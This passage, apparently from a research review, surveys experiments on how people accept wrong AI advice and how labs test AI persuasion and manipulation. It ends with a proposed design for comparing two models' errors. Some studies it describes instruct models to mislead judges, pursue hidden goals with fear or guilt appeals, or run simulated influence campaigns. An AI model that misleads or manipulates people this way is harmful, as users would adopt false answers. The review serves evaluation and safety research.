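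The penalty formula helps explain why. To maximize their earnings, judges should have declined whenever they were less than 50% sure. In Study 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5%, compared with 37.7% for those without it. People who felt that sure had no reason to decline. Yet in Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out at a loss of 6 cents a question, whereas declining every question would have cost them nothing.

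Payment had little effect on "I don't know" answers, but it changed how people used the AI and improved accuracy in all three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4, accuracy improved only among people with AI. Paid participants asked for advice less often in Study 2 (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4) and Study 3 (4.5 instead of 5.3). That cannot explain the improvement in Study 4, where everyone in the AI groups saw the advice. Accuracy there doubled from 7% to 14%, so people who stood to lose money must have rejected the AI's advice more often.

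Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on facts about films has a fair reason to trust one here, and would be right to answer more questions if that trust were justified. The experiment shows that people did not detect the errors, but not that they were unreasonable to rely on the model.

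Letting people decline to answer reveals much of the harm from AI errors. Without payment in Study 3, people without AI gave 28% right answers, 32% "I don't know" answers and 40% wrong ones. People with AI gave 11%, 2% and 87%. Of the 47-point increase in wrong answers, 17 points correspond to the fall in right answers and 30 to the fall in "I don't know" answers. A judge-advisor experiment that forces everyone to choose an option would miss most of this harm, because it would count people who did not know as wrong from the start or as lucky guessers.

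Recording confidence complicates these experiments, because having to rate an answer may encourage people to give one. Study 2 asked for a confidence rating after each question, and its unpaid participants without AI declined 17% of the time, about half the rate in Study 3, which dropped the ratings.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both sets of experiments found that accuracy improved when the AI was wrong. Payment with feedback raised it by 15 points in the reasoning experiment, and payment alone raised it by 5 to 7 points in the film experiments. Payment with feedback also doubled the rejection of wrong advice, while payment alone barely restored "I don't know" answers. These two results don't conflict, because a judge can reject a model's answer without admitting ignorance.

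Some of the difference in size comes from the questions. People can often solve a reasoning problem by trying harder, and payment and feedback raised accuracy on these problems by 22 points when people had no AI. Trying harder does not help people remember a detail in a film that they never noticed, such as a turtle. Without AI, payment raised accuracy on the film questions by 5 points in one experiment and not at all in the other two.

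Payment seems to have protected people better in the film experiments than in the reasoning experiment. In the film experiments, unpaid participants with AI got 61–74% fewer questions right than those without it, and paid participants got 41–48% fewer. In the reasoning experiment, the loss stayed near 28% with or without payment. This comparison is rough because the AI was almost always wrong in the film experiments but right about half the time in the reasoning experiment, and a judge who becomes generally warier gains more when nearly all the advice is bad.

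Feedback is the other difference. Only Shaw and Nave told people after each problem whether they had been right, and they always combined this with payment, so their result could come from either or both. An experiment that gave some people both, some only payment, some only feedback and some neither could distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs one, the best evidence on feedback alone comes from judges who weren't paid for accuracy.

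### What four wrong answers teach a judge

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor that had been wrong in the first four conversations still persuaded 61% of judges in the fifth with feedback (Experiment 1) and 89% without it (Experiment 2). The 89% was about the same as for an advisor that had been right every time (90%).

The judges had been unsure about those final questions, and the advisor was right on about half of them, so the 61% and 89% don't measure how often wrong advice succeeded. The two experiments were also run at different times with different students. Experiment 3 removed both problems by assigning feedback at random and having the advisor always argue against a right answer in the final round.

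| Advisor's record in Experiment 3 | Judges persuaded, with feedback | Judges persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Feedback about a consistently wrong advisor lowered its success in conversation by 27 points, close to the 28-point difference between the first two experiments. Each group had only about 50 judges, so the true reduction could be roughly 10 to 45 points, but random assignment makes the reduction hard to attribute to anything except feedback. Without feedback, the difference between the two track records was not statistically significant.

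A good record also seemed to help an advisor that gave only hints, without reasons, and the difference between the effect on hints and the effect on conversations was not statistically significant on the main measure. This suggests that judges may have learned only whether the assistant's advice was a good or bad clue to the answer, which did not require them to form any relationship with it.

Even when judges knew that an advisor was unreliable, they did not always act on it. After Experiment 1, judges rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it had just persuaded most of them. They also rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for its wrong advice, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. A questionnaire about how much people trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing their answers.

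### A good record makes the next error more convincing

Feedback protected judges from bad advisors but made them easier to mislead when the advisor had been good. An advisor with a perfect record talked 67% of judges out of the right answer they were surest of when they had feedback, compared with 38% when they did not. A difference of 29 points between groups of about 50 is unlikely to be due to chance.

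The judges were reasonable to give the advisor's fifth answer more weight, because four confirmed successes are evidence of competence. They also had reason to trust their own certainty less, since the feedback showed that they had been confidently wrong, by design, on two of the four earlier questions.

Experiment 4 supports the same conclusion. In the group where each claim was equally likely to be true or false, GPT-5 won 74% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the judge. In the final conversation, where half of the claims were again true, it won 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained, because their planned comparison found no significant rise. But as they point out, most of the first-conversation claims in that comparison were true, which made a rise harder to detect.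 The fairer comparison, between 74% and 90%, was exploratory and only just significant. Trust probably does grow a little, but it starts so high that it has more room to fall than to rise.

Human advisors persuaded 51% of judges after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, so they gained almost nothing from a perfect record. Their explanations were often poor, which may have cancelled the benefit of having been right.

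Honest feedback will make an accurate model's rare mistakes more persuasive, because users who check its answers will mostly find them right and come to trust it more. A test that gives judges only the model's errors measures how persuasive those errors are to someone who has just seen it fail. To measure how persuasive they are to a regular user, researchers need to place them after a typical run of the model's correct answers.

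### Learning an advisor's quality without feedback

According to Jones and colleagues, earlier studies by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that judges could learn which human advisors were better without being told any right answers. Why did the judges who talked to chatbots fail to learn this?

A judge can use a numerical estimate to assess how much the advisor knows. A judge who knows roughly when the United States Constitution was signed (1787) will see that an advisor who says 1450 knows little, and may recognize 1778 as a sensible guess. An advisor that only chooses between two options cannot make such an obvious error. An advisor that can also talk to the judge may explain away an answer that looks implausible.

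Pescetelli and Yeung's judges apparently relied on agreement, trusting advisors who confidently agreed with them. This works better than it sounds. On two-option questions, if the judge is right with probability j, the advisor is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

chance of agreeing = j × a + (1 − j) × (1 − a)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 66% of questions and with an advisor who guesses on 50%. Over many questions, this difference lets the judge tell which advisor is better. But a judge who is right only 50% of the time will agree with any advisor on about half the questions, so the rate of agreement gives that judge no information about the advisor's accuracy.

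Jones and colleagues deliberately created the second situation. Judges had been wrong on half of the questions used for the first four conversations, and the advisor agreed with them on exactly half, so agreement carried no information about the advisor's quality. Even a judge who was right 70% of the time would need more than four questions to tell the two advisors in the example apart, because they would differ by less than one agreement on average. The finding that judges learned nothing without feedback therefore applies to short exchanges on questions where people's own knowledge is a poor guide. People may learn more about a chatbot's accuracy by using it for longer on familiar subjects.

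It may also lead users to trust a chatbot because of its mistakes. The formula assumes that the chatbot's errors are independent of the user's, but a chatbot that repeats popular misconceptions will agree with users who share them.

Judges in the experiment without feedback seemed somewhat aware of how accurate the advisor was. They estimated that the always-right advisor had said incorrect things less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), and they accepted its claims more often during the first four conversations. But they did not carry this over to the final conversation. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

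The quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues complied less with Claude's false claims as the quiz went on, although the described procedure revealed the right answers only at the end. Compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. If the fall was steady, compliance started near 53% and ended near 39%. Since 30% of answers would have been wrong anyway, the part that Claude can account for would have shrunk from roughly 23 points to 9. Compliance with DeepSeek's false claims fell by 1.3 points per question, while compliance with human persuaders' false claims did not fall.

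After quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the gap was less than one point (59.1% against 60.0%). This difference makes it more likely that people learned from catching Claude in an error. If the gap arose only because people who know more tend to resist on one question after another, a similar gap should have appeared with human persuaders.

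The persuader was easier to catch in that quiz, because a single absurd claim, such as the one about Lassie Armstrong, can expose it. The physics and probability questions that Jones and colleagues used often misled people who felt certain. The quiz also had ten questions instead of five and offered prizes for accuracy, which may have made people pay more attention.

Claude's repetitive style is another possible cause of the decline. An AI grader counted more repeated rhetorical features in Claude's and DeepSeek's messages than in the human persuaders', and people may have tired of them. But compliance with Claude's true claims did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against this explanation, since those messages presumably had the same style. Believing the persuader was a machine does not seem to explain the decline either. About half of the people paired with a human thought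 they were talking to an AI, and they did not become significantly more resistant to false claims.

An average over the whole session hides this change. By the time judges see their fifth false claim, they have often had a chance to catch an earlier one, unlike a user who rarely sees an error. Judges' responses to the first error they see are therefore closer to ordinary use, but measuring them requires many more participants because each judge can provide only one.

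## How existing AI persuasion evaluations compare

Most tests of AI persuasion look like judge-advisor experiments but ask for an opinion instead of an answer that can be right or wrong. A person rates how much they agree with a statement, reads or discusses a model's argument for it, and rates it again. The statement is usually political, such as "The minimum wage should rise." Researchers can measure how much people's ratings change, but not whether their views become more accurate. The experiments by Liu et al. and Jones et al. are exceptions, because their questions had right answers.

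### Tests of opinion change

Anthropic published an early test of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in April 2024. Its models and a group of human writers wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, including one that governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. An argument's score was the second rating minus the first. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, scored about as well as the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion. Most participants' ratings rose by one point or did not change.

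As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings hardly changed, which Anthropic took to mean that the control had worked. But this control is weak, because someone who wants to please the researchers can easily raise a rating from 4 to 5 on an opinion about AI companions, yet would feel foolish doubting the freezing point of water. A group that rated the same opinions twice without reading an argument would have been more informative.

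OpenAI's tests from that period were less like a judge-advisor experiment. In 2024, the company had people rate how persuasive its o1 model's replies were compared with replies from a Reddit debating forum. In other tests, one model tried to get another to hand over money or say a secret word. None of these tests recorded whether a person changed their mind.

Later experiments used live conversations and proper control groups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final rating between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It was 8.3 points when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could,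 and 10.6 when they told it to provide facts and evidence. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

These instructions can change how models rank. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models persuaded the most people and Grok the fewest. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 came second of four models when its only instruction was to persuade, raising support for the argued position by 17.1 percentage points. When it was told to use information, its effect fell to 12.7 points and it came last, while the other three models improved slightly. A test of assigned falsehoods could have the same problem, so evaluators should try more than one instruction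 before ranking models.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people of proven skill, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the model that had beaten them, but it still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

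The gap closed only when the researchers made the model write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The researchers limited length and speed together, so either limit could have closed the gap. Still, judge-advisor experiments with short messages may underestimate how persuasive a wrong answer is at the length chatbots normally write. Jones and colleagues, for example, limited their models' messages to 300 characters.

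### Tests of what people do

People can agree with an argument without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

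The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence by itself, because with only 15 versions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The effect of one instruction is more convincing. Telling the model to use information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as they did (12 and 13 percentage points). One reason may be that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

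*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India gave an opinion from 0 to 100 about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or flipped cards with written information, and gave their opinion again. Afterwards they could back that opinion with part of a bonus, for example by donating to a campaign group or investing in a fund. Participants learned at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

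Because the cards also favored one side, the comparison measures how much more persuasive the model was than one-sided text, not its total persuasive effect. In the health studies, one version of the model strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did, but it may still have been persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues also count how many people change sides, rather than measuring how far each person moves. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a "flip", but a move from 10 to 49 does not. This is a sensible way to find out how many people would vote differently, but like the switch rate, it misses shifts that don't change which side a person is on.

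The Google DeepMind study is most useful for separating how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript therefore can't replace recording what people decide.

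### Two donation studies with different results

The last of the experiments with expert persuaders measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a fundraiser increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the model increased it by 21 pence.

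*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) found no such effect. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third received no advice. The study had 572 participants, including the advisors.

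People rated the AI advisor as much more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human one. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The two studies are compatible because one model was instructed to raise money and the other only to give advice. The advising model affirmed what the person intended to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The same model gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20 when asked the question directly, outside a conversation.

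The advice was so close to what people would have given anyway that the experiment could hardly have detected ordinary advice taking. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people moved 39% of the way toward advice on average. If everyone would have given £30 without advice and moved that far toward a suggestion of £37, donations would rise by less than £3. The margin of error on the difference between AI advice and no advice was nearly £6, so the true effect of the AI advice could be anywhere from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

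Group averages can also miss influence completely. If one person plans to give nothing, another plans to give £70, and both follow advice to give £35, the average stays at £35 even though the advice changed both decisions. Maier and colleagues can partly rule this out because they asked everyone with an advisor for a first, non-binding amount. That amount accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations, so most people probably stayed fairly close to their plans. For the conversations that included a suggested amount, researchers could also calculate each person's weight of advice.

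The study is good evidence against relying on ratings alone. An advisor who agrees with someone can seem very convincing without changing what that person does. If people only rated how convincing a model's wrong answers were, the highest score might go to a model that repeated their own mistakes.

### Tests without human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so AI labs have looked for alternatives. In 2024, Anthropic tried having models rate how persuasive arguments were, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments.

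Anthropic's recent system cards, its reports on each new model, describe a different kind of test. According to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the company introduced it with Claude Mythos Preview. The model runs a political influence campaign, such as discouraging people from voting, on simulated social media platforms with moderators and opponents. To measure ability separately from safeguards, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests.

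The results have varied. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the finished model refused. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. It added that the test relies on simulation and appears to be saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to distinguish stronger models. The contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also covers influence campaigns.

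These tests measure whether a malicious operator could hand a campaign over to a model. Such a campaign may depend more on posting a lot and avoiding moderators than on persuading any one reader. A model could therefore score high with weak arguments, and a model that is bad at running fake accounts could still give users very convincing wrong answers.

Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to argue for positions ranging from the harmless (cake is better than pie) to the clearly harmful (support for radicalization). Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

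### The designs side by side

| Evaluation | What the person does | What counts as success | Right answer? | First answer? | Control | Money at stake for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-advisor experiment | Answers, gets advice, answers again | Moving toward the advice or adopting it | Yes | Yes | In some studies, answering without advice | In some studies, a bonus for accuracy |
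| Anthropic, 2024 | Rates a claim, reads an argument, rates it again | Higher support | No | Yes | Arguments against known facts | None described |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Rates a statement, chats, rates it again | Higher agreement than the control group | No | Yes | No persuasive conversation | Fixed fee only |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, expert persuaders | Rates a statement, chats, rates it again; in one study, may donate | Higher agreement or larger gifts than the control group | No | Yes, for opinions | Neutral chat | £1 to keep or give in the donation study |
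| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | Gives an opinion, chats, may sign or donate | More signatures, gifts or support than the control group | No | Yes, for opinions | Neutral chat | A bonus to keep or give |
| Chen and colleagues | Chats or watches an advertisement, then gives an opinion | More people supporting the argued position | No | Yes, in the second experiment | Unrelated video or blank page | None described |
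| Akbulut and colleagues | Rates an option, chats, rates it again, may commit money | A stronger or reversed opinion, or a commitment | No | Yes | One-sided cards | A bonus to keep, give or invest |
| Maier and colleagues | Plans a donation, chats, decides | Not a persuasion test; compares donations | No | Only with an advisor | No advice | A chance of £97 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No person takes part | The model carries out a simulated campaign | No | No | Not applicable | None |
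| Kowal and colleagues | No change of mind needed | The model tries to persuade | No | No | Not applicable | None |

Several of these experiments involve real money, but none pays participants for correct answers. A donation shows how much someone cares about a cause. Researchers can pay a bonus for accuracy only when the questions have known answers.

### Why opinion change cannot separate right claims from wrong ones

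Suppose model A moves people's opinions by 10 points whether its claims are true or false, while model B moves them by 18 points with true claims and 2 with false ones. If each model uses true and false claims equally often, both average 10 points and get the same score on an opinion test. But people are much safer with model B, because its false claims move them far less.

Someone may change their rating of a minimum wage policy for a good reason, such as learning a true and relevant fact, or because an invented statistic misled them. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the ratings, because the ratings look identical and there is no correct level of support for a policy to compare them with.

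Fact-checking a model's claims only partly shows how persuasive its errors are. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Anthropic's 2024 results hinted at the same pattern, since the most persuasive instruction was the one that allowed models to make up facts and sources. These results show that persuasive models can be inaccurate, but they don't show that the inaccurate claims persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts may convince people with the true ones while also including false ones.

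Across 13 conditions in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, as one would expect if false claims also persuade. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

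This is the best evidence from opinion research that people fail to notice false claims, and it fits the many judge-advisor experiments that found only small differences in how persuasive right and wrong advice were. But the evidence is correlational. Participants were not randomly assigned to hear true or false claims, one conversation could contain dozens of claims, and conditions with more claims also differed in who or what was doing the persuading. Judge-advisor experiments can avoid these problems by randomly assigning right and wrong advice.

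The researchers told the models which side to argue for but not which false statements to make, so the false claims in these conversations are not clearly either natural errors or assigned falsehoods. They may resemble the errors a chatbot makes when a user asks it to defend an opinion, but they are a poor guide to the errors it makes when answering a plain factual question.

### Why ten points is not a weight of advice

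It is tempting to compare a 10-point shift in opinion with a weight of advice, since both describe how far someone moved. Suppose a person rates a statement at 40 and, after a model argues for full agreement, rates it at 50. The shift is 10 points. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 0.17. The same 10 points can correspond to very different weights:

| First rating | Final rating | Shift | Weight, if the model argues for 100 | Changed sides? |
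|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.17 | No, now neutral |
| 45 | 55 | 10 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 0.50 | No, already agreed |

To convert the results, researchers need each person's ratings, because the published means can give the wrong average weight even when they include the average first rating. The people who start at 0 and 80 have an average first rating of 40 and an average final rating of 50, which suggests a weight of 0.17. Their actual weights are 0.10 and 0.50, which average 0.30.

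Even then, the weight depends on a guess about what the model was advising. An advisor who says the Suez Canal opened in 1830 gives a specific number, but a model that argues for a higher minimum wage doesn't specify a point on an agreement scale. A reader might take it to be arguing for 75 instead of 100, in which case moving from 40 to 50 would give a weight of 0.29.

Shifts in opinion do not convert to switch rates either, because an average shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving from 60 to 70 or from a fifth of people moving from 25 to 75. The scales also differ. One point on Anthropic's scale from 1 to 7 equals about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report are shares of people who support a position, so they do not measure how far opinions moved.

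Among people who first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI model in the expert experiments ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. This is probably the closest these experiments come to a switch rate, but it counts people who came to support a policy rather than people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

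### What persuasion tests cover better

People ask chatbots many questions that have no agreed correct answer, such as how to vote, whether to leave a job or whether a policy is fair. A judge-advisor experiment can measure how far advice moves someone on such questions, but it cannot count errors. Opinion tests are designed for these questions, and they can also detect influence from a one-sided selection of true facts, which an evaluation limited to wrong answers would miss.

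Persuasion researchers have also done more to test whether the effect lasts. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, researchers asked 2,782 participants in the expert experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation study showed no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

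Judge-advisor experiments usually collect the final answer within minutes of the advice, so they cannot show whether people go on believing a wrong answer. The political results may not apply to other kinds of questions. A mistaken belief about a drug interaction may disappear when the person reads the leaflet, or last for years because nothing contradicts it. Researchers could find out by asking the same questions again a month later, if they waited until then to tell participants the right answers. That delay would be hard to justify for medical or financial questions.

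Tests of willingness measure how often a model agrees to mislead people when instructed to, which judge-advisor experiments can miss. The harm from such requests depends on this rate as well as on how persuasive the model is. A model that accepts 10% of them and persuades 70% of people misleads 7 people per 100 requests, while one that accepts every request and persuades 40% misleads 40. A judge-advisor experiment that assigned falsehoods and excluded refusals would rank the first model as more dangerous. The refusal rate doesn't matter for natural errors.

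## Designing an evaluation of wrong AI advice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model's mistakes are harder to resist than those of the model it will replace. The design below illustrates how a judge-advisor experiment could answer that. It compares two invented models, A and B, using natural errors that both made on the same questions. Nobody has run this experiment, and a researcher with different aims would change many of its numbers.

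### What to estimate, and in which groups

The experiment estimates how many right answers people give up because of a model's wrong one:

effect of errors = switch rate after wrong advice − rate of the same change without advice

Both rates cover only judges whose first answer was right. The developer's question is whether this effect is larger for B than for A.

| Group | What judges see before the final answer | Judges |
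|---|---|---|
| No advice | The question again, for the same minimum time | 70 |
| Bare answer | One line naming the AI assistant's answer | 135 |
| Full response, model A | A complete reply saved from model A | 135 |
| Full response, model B | A complete reply saved from model B | 135 |

Two-option questions have only one wrong answer, so one group shown only that answer can serve as the comparison for both models. The difference in switch rates between that group and a group shown a model's full response measures how much the model's explanation adds to the effect of its answer. The no-advice group can be smaller because its switch rate is the same for both models and cancels out when researchers subtract one model's effect from the other's. They still need this group to tell whether a switch rate of, say, 40% is mostly due to the model's advice.

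Judges read saved replies instead of chatting with the model. This is somewhat less realistic, which matters because a conversation was much more persuasive than a one-line hint in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. But it ensures that every judge in a group sees the same text for a given question and that the model cannot correct its mistake partway through. A smaller study with live conversations could follow.

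### The questions and the order of steps

To build the question pool, the researchers run each model ten times on several thousand two-option questions with settled answers. They keep 60 "contested" questions that both models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, and that about half of people answer correctly without help. For each contested question, they save one right and one wrong reply from each model. They also save right replies to some ordinary questions that both models always answer correctly.

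Evaluators can find errors quickly by looking at questions where the model is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI model was wrong on 76 of a subset of 122 low-confidence questions, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. But neither this method nor a pool of contested questions will capture the mistakes a model makes every time, so those need a separate test.

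Each judge then goes through these steps:

1. The judge learns that everyone answers twice, and that any advice comes from an AI assistant that is right most of the time but not always.
2. The judge answers 30 questions, 20 contested and 10 ordinary, and rates their confidence in each answer.
3. The computer picks 20 questions for the second round. Five are contested questions the judge got right, which come with the model's wrong reply. Five are contested questions the judge got wrong, which come with its right reply. The rest are the ordinary questions, with right replies.
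4. For each question, the judge sees their first answer, reads the reply, marks which option the assistant recommended, and gives a final answer and confidence rating.
5. The judge learns the right answers and receives any accuracy bonus after the last question.

The AI's first few replies should all be correct, as they usually are in ordinary use. If half of people answer each contested question correctly, about 99% of judges will give at least five right and five wrong initial answers.

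Having the judge mark which option the AI recommended confirms that they read the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a stricter check: participants also had to select the features the AI had highlighted. This stricter check makes people read more carefully than they normally would, and it would not work when the AI gives only an answer, without highlighting any features.

Judges also have to work without outside help, because someone who pastes the question into another chatbot is no longer responding to model A or B. Liu and colleagues told participants that they would exclude anyone who used web search or AI tools. This ban makes errors harder to catch than in ordinary use, so the results describe people who do not check the advice against other sources.

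Fifteen of the 20 replies are right, the same 75% as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. This mix affects raw counts of overrides. That paper reports that overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, because there was three times as much right advice to override. Participants still noticed some of the errors, since they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice.

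### How many judges the comparison needs

The number of judges depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is 10 percentage points, such as a switch rate of 36% for one model and 46% for the other. The gap between human persuaders and Claude in the quiz experiment was about this size, although those figures measured compliance. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of trials per model:

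trials = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two switch rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models' true switch rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.36 and 0.46, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4788 ÷ 0.01, or about 375 trials per model.

That figure assumes that every trial is independent, but five answers from one judge are not. Some people give way easily and others hardly ever do, so a judge's fifth answer is partly predictable from the first four. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the number of trials by

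1 + (trials per judge − 1) × correlation between one judge's trials

If each judge sees five wrong replies and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The study then needs about 675 trials per model, which requires 135 judges.

| Wrong replies per judge | Trials per model | Judges per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 375 |
| 5 | 675 | 135 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 105 |

Five wrong replies per judge is a reasonable compromise. Using ten reduces the number of judges needed per model by only 30, and it gives each judge twice as many chances to learn that the assistant is unreliable.

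The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, though a plausible one. The spread of individual results that Liu and colleagues report implies a correlation of roughly 0.15 for people misled by human persuaders and nearly 0.25 for people misled by Claude. At 0.25, the study would need 150 judges per model. The number of judges needed depends far more on the size of the difference the study is meant to detect. Telling 41% from 46% would take about 550 per model.

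The researchers will also have to exclude some participants. Jones and colleagues excluded 11–14% of the people they recruited for their first three experiments, mostly for failing attention checks, answering too fast or consulting outside sources. To end up with 475 judges across the four groups after similar exclusions, the researchers should recruit about 545 people.

### When two models make different mistakes

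Contested questions allow a fair comparison because both models made the same mistake on them, but most of the models' errors are not shared. A stronger model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes may be subtler. Its average switch rate can therefore rise even if it argues for any given error no more persuasively than the weaker model does.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Judges who start with the right answer accept 20% of errors that are easy to spot and 50% of errors that are hard to spot, whichever model makes them.

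| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are easy to spot | 70 | 8 |
| Errors that are hard to spot | 30 | 32 |
| Average switch rate on its own errors | 29% | 44% |
| Right answers lost per 1,000 questions | 29 | 18 |

The stronger model seems 15 points more persuasive when it is wrong, although judges respond to both models in exactly the same way. It also leads judges to give up fewer right answers. A developer who saw only the switch rates might hold back the better model.

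Researchers have three ways to deal with this, and each has a drawback. One is to test only the errors the models share. This would correctly show no difference between these models, but it would cover only a small and unusual set of mistakes. Two models trained on similar text probably share many popular misconceptions, which people may find tempting whichever model explains them.

Instructing the models to argue for an assigned wrong answer makes every question usable, since both models can argue for the same one. But this measures how well a model misleads when told to, and the scores partly reflect how often each model refuses or concedes.

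Weighting keeps the natural errors and adjusts for the mix of easy and hard ones. If the two kinds count equally, both models in the example score 35%. Weighting requires a measure of how hard an error is to spot, such as how often a separate group catches it when given time and a search engine. It cannot adjust for differences that nobody has measured. It can also adjust too much. If a model's errors are hard to spot because the model explains them well, weighting by difficulty removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

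The most useful figures for deciding whether to release a model are its error rate and the unadjusted switch rate on its own errors, because together they describe what users will experience. Shared errors are more useful for testing whether a model has become better at defending mistakes. The design can serve both purposes if it adds a second study in which judges see a random sample of each model's own errors.

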